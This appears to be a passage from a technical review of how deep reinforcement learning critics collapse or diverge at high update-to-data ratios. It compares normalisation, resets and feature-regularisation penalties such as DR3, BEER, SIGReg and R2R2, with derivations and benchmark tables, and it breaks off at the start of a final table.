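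Bu and colleagues' layer-normalisation experiment is the most detailed test at a high update-to-data ratio. They trained 32 pairs of Walker2d agents at a ratio of 4. The two agents in each pair had the same seed, but only one had layer normalisation in its critics.

| Median result, except flags | Plain critic | With layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Runs flagged by step 80,000 | 17 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
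| Growth of Q-values, g per 1,000 steps | 0.160 | 0.121 |
| Largest Q-value magnitude | 182,000 | 5,190 |
| Rank lost since learning began | 25% | 5% |
| Dormant units at the end | 83% | 0% |
| Return in the 15 pairs with no flag | 252 | 85 |

Layer normalisation kept the rank high and the units active and prevented every flag, but the agents ended with about a third of the return of those with a plain critic. This is good evidence that healthy-looking features don't guarantee good returns. It can't show what causes divergence, because normalisation changed rank, dormancy and Q-value growth together. Bu and colleagues make the same point. The return comparison also leaves out the 17 pairs in which the plain critic diverged, and a normalised critic might overtake a plain one in a longer run.

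The size of the network and batch mattered even more. At a ratio of 16 on Walker2d, the guard flagged all ten runs with 2,048-unit networks within 30,000 steps. Over 40,000 steps, it flagged none of the 24 runs with standard 256-unit networks and batches of 256. The median of the largest |Q| in each of those 24 runs was 349. Bu and colleagues changed the actor, the critic and the batch size together, so they can't attribute the difference to any one change. Even so, results from the large, unnormalised critics may not apply to ordinary SAC.

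Resets provide the best evidence that the critics with dormant units on HalfCheetah could have worked better. At an update-to-data ratio of 16, Bu and colleagues reinitialised both critics, their target networks and their optimiser state whenever more than 10 per cent of units were nearly silent, with at least 8,000 steps between resets. The critics met this condition every time, so they were reset every 8,000 steps.

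| Six HalfCheetah pairs | No resets | Resets | Pairs in which resets led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median return at step 41,000 | 305 | 76 | 1 of 6 |
| Median of average return, steps 20,000–60,000 | 282 | 376 | 5 of 6 |
| Median of average return, steps 50,000–60,000 | 491 | 877 | 6 of 6 |
| Median return at step 60,000 | 506 | 1,229 | 6 of 6 |

Returns dipped after each reset, so the agents with resets were behind at step 41,000, only 3,000 steps after a reset. By the end they were ahead in all six pairs. The agents without resets also did no better than agents at a ratio of 4, whose median return at step 60,000 was 592. The existing critics could still learn, but new ones learned faster from the data in the buffer. A reset replaces the features, the Q-values and the optimiser's running averages at once, so the gain could come from any of them.

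## Penalties and auxiliary losses that keep features spread out

A reset throws away useful features along with damaged ones. A milder approach leaves the weights in place and adds a term to the critic's loss that discourages collapse:

L = L_TD + c·R

Here R measures a fault in the features and c sets the strength of the correction. Researchers have proposed many choices of R since 2020, but they tested most of them on fixed datasets or on agents that make few updates per environment step, so evidence at high update-to-data ratios is limited.

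### Evening out the singular values

The thresholded rank is a whole number, so it has no useful gradient. Kumar and colleagues instead penalised the gap between the largest and smallest singular values of the features:

R = σ²_max − σ²_min

They computed both values on each training batch and set c = 0.001. A gradient step on R shrinks the features along their strongest direction and stretches them along their weakest, each in proportion to its singular value, and leaves the directions in between unchanged.

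Suppose the singular values are 10, 4, 1, 0.1 and 0.05. The derivative of the penalty R is 20 with respect to the largest and −0.1 with respect to the smallest, so the penalty mostly shrinks the largest. It does nothing to raise a singular value that has reached zero. Unlike the thresholded rank, the penalty also depends on scale, and it falls to a hundredth of its value if every feature becomes ten times smaller.

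The extra computation is a singular value decomposition at every update. For a batch of n states with d features each, where n is no larger than d, it grows roughly as n²d. This is small for a DQN batch of 32 with 512 features, but about 16,000 times larger for the 2,048-unit critics and batches of 2,048 that Bu and colleagues used.

In the offline gridworld, with 200 gradient steps per round, the penalty made rank decline gradually and level off instead of collapsing. The penalty also improved offline DQN on all 16 Atari games, by a median of 74.5 per cent, when training used 5 per cent of an earlier DQN agent's experience. Plain DQN generally does badly on small fixed datasets, which makes large percentage gains easier. With the penalty, conservative Q-learning, a stronger baseline, improved on 11 of the 16 games, by a median of 14.1 per cent.

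In online training, the penalty improved Rainbow on 12 of 16 games, by a median of 20.6 per cent, when the agent made four updates per step, 16 times its default ratio. But it lowered the median performance of online DQN by 11.5 per cent. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty treats a symptom, because the critic still learns all its features from bootstrapped targets. They suggest that an auxiliary loss might teach the network useful features and, as a result, keep the rank up.

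### Regressing to the initial outputs

Initial Feature Regularisation (InFeR), which Lyle and colleagues proposed in 2022, adds k extra linear outputs, or heads, to the last hidden layer. Each head gᵢ must keep reproducing what it output before training, multiplied by a constant β:

R = mean over states x of Σ (gᵢ(x; θ) − β·gᵢ(x; θ₀))²

The states come from the replay buffer, and θ₀ denotes the initial weights. Lyle and colleagues used 10 heads, β = 100 and c = 0.1.

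If head i has weights uᵢ, the gradient moves a state's features along uᵢ until the head's output matches its target. The targets differ between states, so a network whose features are all zero, or the same for every state, cannot match them. To fit ten linearly independent outputs exactly, the features need a rank of at least ten. Ten is small for a layer of 512 units, but the gradient also reaches the earlier layers. The method needs a saved copy of the initial network and one extra forward pass per batch.

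Across 57 Atari games, InFeR improved Rainbow overall, mainly on games where Rainbow does much worse than people. The most surprising result was on Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare. Without InFeR, Double DQN, a variant of DQN that reduces overestimation, scored zero throughout training. With InFeR, it overtook plain Rainbow in the last 40 million frames, even though it explores only by taking occasional random actions. InFeR improved Double DQN only slightly on average, and the significant improvements were all on sparse-reward games.

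InFeR slowed learning on some other games, including Asteroids and Jamesbond. Lyle and colleagues suspected that it limits how far every layer can move from its starting point, which prevents collapse but also makes new targets harder to fit. They tested this by doubling the width of the last hidden layer. On the games where InFeR had hurt Rainbow, the gap narrowed, disappeared or reversed. This supports their explanation and suggests that a narrow critic may lack the capacity to both prevent collapse and fit new targets.

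Lyle and colleagues were interested in agents with unlimited access to their environment, so they did not test InFeR when data was scarce. InFeR's targets stay fixed however many updates the agent makes, which might help at high update-to-data ratios, but features tied to a random network may not be the ones the task requires.

### Penalising similar successive features

The DR3 penalty targets feature co-adaptation. Kumar and colleagues had derived an implicit regulariser that favours similar gradients on the two sides of a Bellman update, and they added an explicit term to oppose it:

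R = Σ φ(s,a)·φ(s′,a′)

The full theory requires dot products between gradients with respect to all the weights, which are slow to compute for every transition. Using only the final layer's gradients reduces these to dot products between features, which take very little compute. This version performed about as well as a more compute-intensive one that also modelled the noise in training.

The gradient of φ·φ′ with respect to φ is φ′, and its gradient with respect to φ′ is φ, so each gradient descent step subtracts a little of each vector from the other. For example, φ = (1, 0.5) and φ′ = (0.5, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.8. After a step of size 0.1, they become (0.95, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.95), which are shorter and have a cosine similarity of about 0.72.

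If the two vectors are parallel, the penalty only shortens them, and it may shorten φ proportionally more than φ′. If φ has length 1 and φ′ has length 1.2, the same step shortens them to 0.88 and 1.1, which raises the ratio of φ′ to φ from 1.2 to 1.25. That ratio determines how far the target moves when the prediction does, so the penalty alone would make learning slightly less stable here. In a real critic, the two vectors share weights and don't move independently, but the example suggests that DR3 helps mostly by changing the vectors' directions.

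Kumar and colleagues tested DR3 offline, with conservative Q-learning (CQL) and random ensemble mixture (REM). The table gives interquartile means across 17 Atari games of normalised scores averaged over all of training.

| Data from an earlier DQN agent | CQL | CQL with DR3 | REM | REM with DR3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 1 per cent | 43.7 | 56.9 | 4.0 | 16.5 |
| Random 5 per cent | 78.1 | 105.7 | 25.9 | 60.2 |
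| First 10 per cent | 59.3 | 65.8 | 53.3 | 73.8 |

DR3 also reduced the damage when training started from a critic that already performed well. In tasks where a simulated robot must navigate a maze, DR3 raised CQL's score after 2 million updates from 1 to 26 on one of the largest mazes. On one small maze the score fell from 46 to 41, well within the variation between runs. Even with DR3, the Atari agents declined somewhat from their peaks.

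DR3 raised CQL's median score on Atari by 31.5 per cent, compared with 14.1 per cent for the singular-value penalty. The comparison is rough because the figures come from separate sets of experiments, but DR3 seems to have worked better than the penalty, which was designed to raise rank directly. DR3 also prevented rank collapse, although it has no term that measures rank.

### A limit on similarity from the Bellman equation

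DR3 reduces the dot product however small it already is. *Adaptive Regularization of Representation Rank as an Implicit Constraint of Bellman Equation*, by He and colleagues, instead asks how similar successive features can be before they contradict the observed reward. With a linear final layer, the Bellman equation becomes w·(φ − γφ′) = r, where φ′ is the average feature vector over the possible next states and actions. As in the comparison of TD3 with CURL, this requires ‖φ − γφ′‖ ≥ |r|/‖w‖. Squaring and expanding gives

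‖φ‖² − 2γφ·φ′ + γ²‖φ′‖² ≥ r²/‖w‖²

Solving for φ·φ′ and dividing by the two lengths gives a limit on the cosine similarity:

cos(φ, φ′) ≤ (‖φ‖² + γ²‖φ′‖² − r²/‖w‖²) / (2γ‖φ‖‖φ′‖)

Suppose both feature vectors and w have length 1, γ = 0.99 and the reward is 0.5. The upper limit on the feature vectors' cosine similarity is then (1 + 0.9801 − 0.25)/1.98, or about 0.87, so they must be at least 29 degrees apart. Increasing ‖w‖ to 10 raises the limit to 0.999, so larger final-layer weights can almost remove the constraint.

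With zero reward, the limit never restricts the cosine. In the example it becomes 1.9801/1.98, just above the largest possible cosine, 1. The same holds for vectors of any length, because (‖φ‖ − γ‖φ′‖)² cannot be negative, so ‖φ‖² + γ²‖φ′‖² is at least 2γ‖φ‖‖φ′‖.

He and colleagues turn the limit into a penalty called BEER:

R = max(0, cos(φ, φ′) − limit)

BEER sets c = 0.001 and treats both φ′ and the limit as constants when computing the gradient. The penalty acts only above the limit, where its gradient rotates φ away from φ′ without changing the length of φ. The calculation needs only a few dot products per transition. The limit is derived from the Bellman equation alone, so a critic with zero TD error already satisfies it, and BEER can act only where the critic still has an error.

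In tests with one update per step on 12 DeepMind Control tasks, BEER had the best peak score on every task. Its average was 536, compared with 335 for SAC, 272 for InFeR, 265 for TD3 and 223 for DR3. He and colleagues also measured the error in the critic's value estimates on four of the tasks, and BEER's was generally the smallest.

BEER scored 751 and TD3 235 on a sparse-reward version of a task where the agent swings up and balances a pole. This gap is hard to explain, because the published penalty is zero on every transition without reward. Either the few rewarded transitions made a big difference, or the implementation differs from the formula. The comparison with DR3 is also doubtful. He and colleagues describe DR3 as maximising the dot product of successive features, whereas the original penalty minimises it. If their code followed that description, DR3's low score is not evidence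 against the original method.

### Features with an isotropic Gaussian distribution

More recent work controls the distribution of the features as a whole. Saheb Pasand, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations*, start from the problem of tracking a moving target. Let Σ be the average of φφᵀ, b the average of φ times the target, and e the gap between the final-layer weights and the best weights for the current target. If Σ stays constant and gradient descent takes very small steps, then

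d‖e‖²/dt = −4eᵀΣe − 2eᵀΣ⁻¹(db/dt)

The first term shrinks the error, and the second comes from the target's movement. Both depend on the eigenvalues of Σ, which are the squared singular values of the feature matrix divided by the number of states.

The final layer closes the gap to its target at a rate of 2λ along a direction with eigenvalue λ. If the target moves at a constant speed v, the critic's output lags behind it by v/(2λ). If two directions share a total variance of 2 equally, the lag is 0.5v in each. If the eigenvalues are instead 1.9 and 0.1, the lags are 0.26v and 5v, and the total squared error is about 50 times larger.

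Equal spread is the safest choice when the target could move in any direction. If the target moves only along the strong direction, the uneven features do better, with a lag of 0.26v instead of 0.5v. The theorem also assumes the features are fixed, while a real critic changes them as it learns. Saheb Pasand and colleagues acknowledge that evenly spread features may not suit tasks that need highly structured ones.

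Features can have equal variance in every direction and still follow distributions of different shapes. One argument for a Gaussian is that it rarely produces extreme values, which could cause sudden large errors. In a small regression experiment with changing targets, heavier-tailed features often led to brief jumps in error even when their variance was equal in every direction.

To produce such features, they use Sketched Isotropic Gaussian Regularisation (SIGReg), which came from self-supervised learning, where networks train on unlabelled data. At each update, SIGReg projects the batch's features onto a few random unit vectors. For each projection z, it compares the observed distribution with a Gaussian of mean zero and variance s², using characteristic functions. At a frequency t, the squared difference is

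(mean cos(tz) − exp(−s²t²/2))² + (mean sin(tz))²

The cosine part depends on the spread and tails of the projections, and the sine part on their symmetry. If the projections are bunched near zero, the average cosine is too close to 1 and the gradient pushes them apart, while if they are too spread out, the gradient pulls them in. Drawing new random directions at each update eventually covers the whole feature space without a singular value decomposition.

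The main tests used PQN, a version of Q-learning without a replay buffer. SIGReg improved performance on 51 of 57 Atari games, with a median gain of 138 per cent in the area under the learning curve. It also kept the feature rank higher and left fewer units dormant. The gains with PPO were smaller. Training also became more stable on simulated robots in Isaac Gym, a simulator that runs many environments in parallel.

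Saheb Pasand and colleagues compared SIGReg with other methods on ten Atari games to test whether spreading out the features was enough. SIGReg had a larger average gain than weight orthogonalisation, a limit on feature length, or the covariance penalty from VICReg, a computer vision method. The VICReg penalty makes features uncorrelated and equally variable but does not control the shape of their distribution. Matching only the sine or only the cosine part also worked less well than matching both. The researchers conclude that maximising rank cannot fully explain the improvement.

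Saheb Pasand and colleagues also found that an optimiser that rescales gradients using curvature estimates produced more nearly Gaussian features without any penalty. Adding SIGReg to an ordinary optimiser significantly narrowed its performance gap with the curvature-based one, with much less computation. This is indirect evidence that some of the curvature-based optimiser's benefit comes from its effect on the features. They leave off-policy actor-critic agents, the usual subject of high-ratio experiments, to future work.

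### Simplicial embeddings

A network can also keep its features within bounds without an extra loss. Simplicial embeddings divide a layer's outputs into L groups of V entries and apply a softmax within each group:

φ_lv = exp(z_lv/τ) / (exp(z_l1/τ) + … + exp(z_lV/τ))

z is the output before the softmax, and τ is the temperature. The entries in each group are positive and sum to 1, so increasing one reduces the others. A low temperature brings each group closer to a single 1 among zeros. Near that extreme, very little gradient passes through the softmax.

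The squared entries in a group add up to between 1/V and 1, so the length of the whole vector is between √(L/V) and √L. With L = 2 and V = 64, the length is between about 0.18 and 1.41. The features therefore cannot vanish or explode, and Q-values can grow very large only if the final-layer weights do.

These bounds do not guarantee a high rank. If every state produces the same softmax outputs, the length is still within bounds but the rank is 1. The softmax also lowers the maximum possible rank to L(V − 1) + 1, because the columns in every group add up to the same vector of ones. With L = 128 and V = 4, the paper's settings for PPO on Atari, the limit is 385 out of 512.

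*Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents* tested a simplicial embedding layer mainly with FastTD3, a version of TD3 that collects data from many simulated environments at once. On humanoid robot tasks, agents with the layer learned faster and finished with higher returns. The effective rank of the actor's features increased, as did that of the critic's features late in training. The layer also improved FastSAC and PPO, with almost no extra computation.

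The gains were clear when the researchers applied the layer to the actor or to both networks, but more moderate when they applied it only to the critic. In PQN, which has no separate actor, a few games improved but the benefit was not consistent. The layer may therefore help more by making the policy less erratic than by repairing the critic, so these results are not strong evidence about critic collapse. The researchers also expect that collapse could still occur when rewards are very sparse or the data changes drastically.

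### Redundancy reduction at 20 updates per step

Few of these experiments used a high update-to-data ratio.

| Method | Main tests | Updates per environment step |
|---|---|---|
| Singular-value penalty | Offline and online Atari | 4 for online Rainbow |
| InFeR | Online Atari | 0.25 by default |
| DR3 | Offline Atari, mazes and robot arms | No new data |
| BEER | DeepMind Control | 1 |
| SIGReg | Atari and simulated robots | No high-ratio test |
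| Simplicial embeddings | Simulated robots in parallel, Atari | No high-ratio test |
| R2R2 | Gym and DeepMind Control | 1, 10 and 20 |

*R2R2* applies redundancy reduction to self-predictive learning, in which an encoder turns each state into a vector z and a second network predicts the next vector from z and the action. The self-prediction loss is

L_SPL = mean of ‖T(z, a) − z′‖²

where T is the predictor and z′ is the encoding of the next state, treated as a constant. The actor and critic use z as an input, so the method regularises the encoder, not the critic's last hidden layer. An encoder that gives every state the same vector would make this loss zero, so self-prediction carries its own risk of collapse.

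R2R2 adds two terms. For a batch of N states and an encoding with d entries, the redundancy term is

L_RR = (1/(d(d − 1))) Σ C_ij², summed over i ≠ j, with C_ij = (1/(N − 1)) Σ z_i z_j

The inner sum runs over the states in the batch. When two entries tend to be large together, the gradient subtracts part of each from the other. Making every entry zero would also minimize this term, so a variance term pushes apart the values of any entry whose standard deviation across the batch is below 1. Both terms have a weight of 0.01 in every experiment. In an ablation with a simulated dog at a ratio of 20, removing either term lowered performance, but removing the redundancy term lowered it more.

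VICReg, which inspired both terms, subtracts each entry's batch average before computing C. R2R2 skips this step because it would remove a feature that, in theory, self-prediction learns. In a simplified setting, the encoder learns the leading eigenvectors of the transition matrix P. Every row of P sums to 1, so P maps a vector of ones to itself, which makes that vector an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1, the largest possible. Subtracting the batch average removes any constant component, including this eigenvector.

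This argument assumes that centring changes the vectors the agent uses. If the code subtracts the averages only inside the penalty, the encoder's output keeps its constant component. The non-centred version in R2R2 may instead help by discouraging entries from sharing a large offset. If two entries are uncorrelated but each has an average of 10, their centred covariance is zero, so VICReg does not penalise the pair, while the non-centred C_ij is about 100. A large shared offset can dominate the largest singular value, so removing it would raise the effective rank.

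The experiments support leaving out the centring. The centred version performed worse on the simulated dog. On the humanoid running task at an update-to-data ratio of 20, its effective rank fell almost as quickly as that of the agent without R2R2, while the rank with non-centred R2R2 stayed high and stable.

The main agent is TD7, an extension of TD3 that already includes self-prediction. The paper also adds self-prediction to SimbaV2, an actor-critic agent with heavily normalised networks. The resulting agent, SimbaV2-SPL, keeps the original state as an extra input to the actor and critic in case the encoder loses detail. The table gives average scores over 11 control tasks after 500,000 steps, relative to each base agent at a ratio of 1. The base agent for SimbaV2-SPL is the original SimbaV2.

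| Agent | Ratio 1 | Ratio 1 with R2R2 | Ratio 20 | Ratio 20 with R2R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD7 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 1.24 |
| TD7 with layer normalisation in the encoder | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.88 | 1.10 |
| SimbaV2-SPL | 1.16 | 1.15 | 1.34 | 1.38 |

Making 20 times as many updates barely changed TD7's score. With R2R2, the score at a ratio of 20 was about 22 per cent higher. TD7 with a layer-normalised encoder got worse at the higher ratio unless it also had R2R2. MAD-TD had kept its representation stable by updating the encoder only once per environment step, but R2R2 updates it at every gradient step. These results are direct evidence that an encoder can benefit from frequent updates if a penalty keeps its outputs distinct.

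The evidence for the R2R2 penalty is weaker for stronger agents. At a ratio of 20, SimbaV2 scored 1.20 alone, 1.34 with self-prediction, and 1.38 with both self-prediction and R2R2. R2R2 therefore added only 0.04, and the 95 per cent confidence interval around 1.38 runs from 1.19 to 1.61. The penalty also does not always prevent a collapse in performance. On the four Gym tasks at the same ratio, a stripped-down self-predictive agent fell to 0.41 and reached only 0.57 with R2R2. The paper does not fully evaluate R2R2 on images.

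R2R2 adds little computation. On a humanoid task at an update-to-data ratio of 20, SimbaV2 took 0.210 seconds per environment step. Self-prediction raised this to 0.235 seconds, and R2R2 raised it to 0.241.

### When a higher rank does not help

He et al. object to methods that raise rank without limit, arguing that an overly complex critic needs more data and is more sensitive to noise. For example, if linear regression fits the final layer to n noisy targets using k independent features, the noise adds an average of k/n of its variance to the fitted values. With 1,000 transitions, that share is 5 per cent for 50 features and 25 per cent for 250. Extra features help only if they reduce other errors by more than this added variance.

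He et al. draw their main evidence from Lunar Lander, where the agent must land a spacecraft. Adding a relaxed version of BEER to DQN gave a lower rank than plain DQN or InFeR, but also better returns and, near the end of training, a lower error in the estimated values. In a gridworld, BEER had the highest rank of the three and again the lowest error. Accuracy was therefore not tied to high or low rank.

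Lunar Lander is weaker evidence that high rank causes errors. BEER's gradient can only make successive features less similar, which should tend to raise the rank. BEER's lower rank there probably came from an indirect effect, such as a better policy visiting fewer kinds of state.

*R2R2* tested its penalty with the same weights at different update-to-data ratios, using TD7 on a task where a humanoid must stand up. At one update per step, the penalty concentrated the features, lowering the encoder's effective rank from 76.5 to 65.0. At 20 updates per step, the smaller singular values of plain TD7 dropped almost to zero, while the penalty preserved these weak directions by keeping the values well above zero. A rule that always favoured higher rank would therefore have opposed the penalty's effect at the lower ratio.

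## Normalised critics and the need for high update ratios

A penalty is only one term in the loss, so the other terms can override it if their gradients are strong enough. Normalisation instead fixes the size of the features or weights regardless of the loss, by rescaling the features in each forward pass or the weights after each update. Critics normalised in this way mostly still work at high update-to-data ratios. They also learn well at low ratios, so it is less clear that the extra updates are worth making.

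### Features of unit length

Hussing and colleagues stopped divergence in their priming experiment by dividing the critic's feature vector x by its length:

f(x) = x/‖x‖

Output feature normalisation (OFN) scales the features f(x) entering the critic's final layer to unit length and leaves the actor unchanged. The Q-value is w·f(x), where w is the final layer's weights, so it can never exceed ‖w‖. A Q-value of 10,000 therefore requires final-layer weights of length at least 10,000, whereas in a plain critic any layer can inflate the Q-value.

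The division also changes the gradient. If g is the gradient with respect to f, the gradient that reaches x is

(g − (g·f)f) / ‖x‖

The subtraction removes the part of the gradient that points along x, so an update can turn the features but does not directly act on their length. For x = (3, 4) and g = (10, 0), f is (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient at x is (1.28, −0.96), which is perpendicular to x. A vector a hundred times shorter has the same f but receives a gradient of (128, −96). Hussing and colleagues acknowledge that OFN therefore does not limit gradients, but they argue that gradients will not explode if the early layers never produce large values.

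After 100,000 priming updates, the OFN agent later earned returns close to those of a SAC agent that had skipped priming. Its average Q-value was about a tenth of the episode's return, as expected with rewards between 0 and 1, episodes of 1,000 steps and γ = 0.99. The weights stayed smaller than in the plain critic, and most of the scaling took place in the last layer.

Hussing and colleagues then ran ordinary training on 15 DeepMind Control tasks for 500,000 steps, with ten seeds and no new tuning. OFN clearly beat plain SAC at update-to-data ratios of 8 and 32. At 8, its mean and interquartile mean were comparable to those of SAC with periodic resets at 32, which uses four times as many updates. The medians of the methods at 32 overlapped, which suggests that a few tasks account for much of the difference in means.

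One of those tasks was hopper-hop, where SAC with resets beat OFN. Hussing and colleagues suspected that taking the smaller of two critics' estimates made the agent too pessimistic there. With a single critic, OFN outperformed SAC with resets. But single critics were unstable on some other tasks, so normalisation does not generally remove the need for a second critic.

The clearest gains came on four simulated dog tasks, which model-free agents had seldom learned. SAC with resets did no better than a random policy, even at a ratio of 32. OFN learned all four tasks at a ratio of 1, and at a ratio of 8 with resets, it was competitive with TD-MPC2, which plans with a learned model. On these tasks, controlling feature size mattered far more than extra updates.

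In a broader comparison from the same year, Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues tested more than sixty off-policy agents, each with a different combination of regularisers, on 14 tasks from two benchmarks. The best combination varied by task, but some did well on all of them, and a suitably regularised SAC also learned the dog tasks, which had mostly required model-based methods. Hussing and colleagues point out that the comparison does not identify exploding Q-values as the reason plain SAC fails on the dog tasks.

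### Which normalisation keeps units active

OFN normalises features after the ReLU, so it cannot revive a unit that already outputs zero. Normalising the input to the ReLU can prevent the unit from dying. Suppose a unit has pre-activations of 0.4 and 0.8 on a batch of two inputs, and one large update lowers both by 1.2, to −0.8 and −0.4. Without normalisation, the unit then outputs zero for both inputs. With batch normalisation, the normalised values are −1 and 1 both before and after the update, so the unit stays active for the second input.

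With layer normalisation, some units are above the layer's average for any input, so the units can't all be inactive at once. A single unit could still die by falling below the average for every input. Both methods usually include a learned shift, and a very negative shift can switch a unit off despite the normalisation.

Layer normalisation seems to be enough to keep most units active. In the Walker2d pairs that Bu and colleagues trained, it reduced the median share of dormant units to almost zero, although it also lowered returns.

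### Layer normalisation with weight decay

*Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* (2024) introduced BRO, whose critic has about 5 million parameters, roughly seven times as many as an average SAC model. The critic has layer normalisation after every dense layer, and training adds weight decay and full resets. The default update-to-data ratio is 10, and a faster version uses 2. Critic size, the update ratio and the removal of the pessimistic minimum over two critics were among the changes that affected performance most.

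Weight decay has a different role in a normalised critic than in a plain one, where shrinking the weights also shrinks the Q-values. Doubling a normalised layer's incoming weights also doubles the mean and spread of its pre-activations, and the normalisation cancels the change. Shrinking those weights therefore doesn't change the Q-values, but it does affect how fast the layer learns. When the weights are ten times larger, the gradient is ten times smaller, so a step of plain gradient descent changes their direction only a hundredth as much. With Adam, whose steps hardly depend on the scale of the gradient, the direction changes about a tenth as much. Weight decay keeps the weights small, so the layer doesn't gradually stop learning.

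SimBa, which Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *SimBa*, introduced, moves the normalisation to the start of each block. The network first standardises each entry of the observation with a running mean and variance, then applies a linear layer. Each block computes

h ← h + MLP(LayerNorm(h))

where the MLP expands the vector fourfold, applies a ReLU and projects it back. A final layer normalisation comes just before the output layer, so the features that enter the Q-value have a controlled size. BRO's network has no normalisation at that point.

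On the dog and humanoid tasks, adding residual connections to a plain SAC network raised the average return by 50 points, and adding layer normalisation raised it by 150. The full SimBa design raised it by 550, much more than the sum of those two. When Lee and colleagues widened the networks from 0.1 million to 17 million parameters on three humanoid tasks, plain networks got worse while SimBa kept improving. Across 51 tasks, SAC with SimBa matched or beat the leading off-policy agents without relying on a high update ratio.

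They attribute this to a "simplicity bias", which they measure by evaluating untrained networks on a two-dimensional grid of inputs and computing how much of the output consists of low frequencies. Architectures with smoother initial outputs achieved higher returns and scaled better. But the components that make the outputs smoother also control feature size, so we cannot tell from this correlation which property helps the critic.

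### Weights and features on a sphere

Layer normalisation fixes the size of activations but leaves the weights free to grow. In *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that SimBa's weight, feature and gradient norms fluctuated widely during training, and so did its effective learning rate, which is the size of the gradient relative to the weights. Their revised network, SimbaV2, rescales every weight vector to unit length after each update and replaces layer normalisation with division by the vector's length. One block computes

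h̃ = norm(W₂ ReLU(s ⊙ W₁h))

h ← norm((1 − α) ⊙ h + α ⊙ h̃)

Here norm divides a vector by its length, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and s and α are learned vectors. The second line replaces the residual connection with a learned mixture of the old and new features. All of these quantities then stayed stable during training without weight decay or resets.

Scaling an observation to unit length would discard its magnitude, so (1, 0) and (2, 0) would both become (1, 0). SimbaV2 therefore appends a positive constant before scaling. With a constant of 3, the two observations become (0.32, 0, 0.95) and (0.55, 0, 0.83), so they remain distinct.

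The output layer adds a stricter limit than OFN. SimbaV2 predicts probabilities p₁, p₂, … for a fixed list of returns δ₁, δ₂, … between G_min and G_max, and the Q-value is

Q(s,a) = Σ pᵢδᵢ

This average cannot leave the interval, however large the final weights become. The agent also rescales rewards so that returns fit inside the interval. Q-values can therefore no longer grow without bound, though they could still be too high within that range.

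SimbaV2 scored an average of 0.848 across 57 control tasks, after a million samples per task, at an update-to-data ratio of 1. The most compute-intensive version of SimBa averaged 0.818, BRO 0.807 and TD-MPC2 0.749. SimbaV2's score increased further with larger networks and more updates.

Normalisation does not guarantee a high rank, because vectors of unit length can all point in nearly the same direction. *R2R2* tracked the encoder's effective rank in SimbaV2-SPL, the self-predictive version of SimbaV2, on a humanoid running task at an update-to-data ratio of 20. Although the network already normalises its features and weights, the rank was noticeably lower and less stable without the redundancy penalty than with it. These measurements cover only the added encoder, so the critic's last hidden layer may behave differently.

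### Twenty updates or one

Before these architectures, agents with high update ratios mostly controlled overestimation with ensembles of critics. REDQ, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains ten critics at a ratio of 20 and takes the minimum over a random pair for each target. DroQ, from 2022, keeps that ratio but replaces the ensemble with two critics that use dropout and layer normalisation.

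In 2024, Bhatt, Palenicek and colleagues introduced CrossQ, which went back to an update-to-data ratio of 1. They added batch normalisation to SAC's critics, widened them and removed the target networks. They reported that CrossQ matched or surpassed REDQ and DroQ in sample efficiency, with much less computation.

| Agent | Critics | Updates per environment step | Critic updates per step |
|---|---|---|---|
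| REDQ | 10 | 20 | 200 |
| DroQ | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| CrossQ | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The last column overstates how much CrossQ reduces the amount of arithmetic. Its critics have 2,048 units per layer, so the matrix between two hidden layers has 64 times as many entries as in a 256-unit critic. But a graphics processor can compute a wide layer in parallel, while 20 updates have to run one after another.

Batch normalisation had a poor reputation in reinforcement learning, partly because a critic evaluates two kinds of input. The pairs (s,a) come from the replay buffer, while the next pairs (s′,a′) combine a stored state with an action from the current policy. Suppose a unit's pre-activations average 0 on the stored pairs and 2 on the next pairs, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. A pre-activation of 2 is then normalised to 2 in the first batch but 0 in the second, so the same state and action can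 have two Q-values. CrossQ avoids this by joining both sets into one batch with shared statistics.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used the same joint batch in *FlashSAC*. They prefer batch normalisation to layer normalisation because it can draw on the variety in large replay batches and gives the critic a better-conditioned loss, meaning that the loss's curvature differs less between directions.

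CrossQ may also need few updates partly because it has no target network. At a ratio of 1, standard SAC's target weights lag the critic by about 200 environment steps, whereas in CrossQ each new estimate affects the targets immediately. This would make a critic without normalisation more likely to diverge, but normalisation seems to keep training stable.

A normalised critic may still benefit from an update-to-data ratio above 1. In 2025, Palenicek and colleagues found that CrossQ's training dynamics deteriorated at higher ratios. When they added weight normalisation, the agent scaled reliably with more updates on 25 tasks, including the hardest dog and humanoid tasks, without resets.

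### What more updates still buy

The effect of raising the ratio depends on the critic and the task. The table combines separate experiments, so only the direction and rough size of the changes are comparable.

| Agent and tasks | Change in ratio | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SAC, ten DeepMind Control tasks | 1 to 32 | −40% |
| TD7 with a layer-normalised encoder, 11 tasks | 1 to 20 | −12% |
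| OFN, 15 DeepMind Control tasks | 8 to 32 | Slightly lower |
| SimbaV2, four Gym tasks | 1 to 20 | +1% |
| SimbaV2, seven dog and humanoid tasks | 1 to 20 | +31% |

Almost all of SimbaV2's gain came from the dog and humanoid tasks, where the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain runs from 17 to 47 per cent. On the Gym tasks, the agent was probably close to its limit at an update ratio of 1. The 31 per cent figure averages scores relative to each task's baseline, so a task with a low baseline can raise it a lot.

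*R2R2* measured 0.21 seconds per environment step for SimbaV2 on a humanoid task. At that speed, a run of 500,000 steps at a ratio of 20 takes about 29 hours. The updates alone would take about an hour and a half at a ratio of 1.

Rybkin and colleagues' scaling fits give a way to weigh this cost. In their formula, the data requirement D(U) falls towards a floor, D_min, as the ratio U rises, and the number of updates is U × D(U). Suppose half of the data requirement at U = 1 is above the floor and the exponent is 0.5, so that D = 0.5 + 0.5/√U in units of the requirement at U = 1. If one environment step costs as much as k updates, the total cost is proportional to D(U)·(k + U), which is lowest at the U that satisfies k = 2U^1.5 + U.

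| Ratio | Data needed | Updates needed | Step cost at which this ratio is cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|
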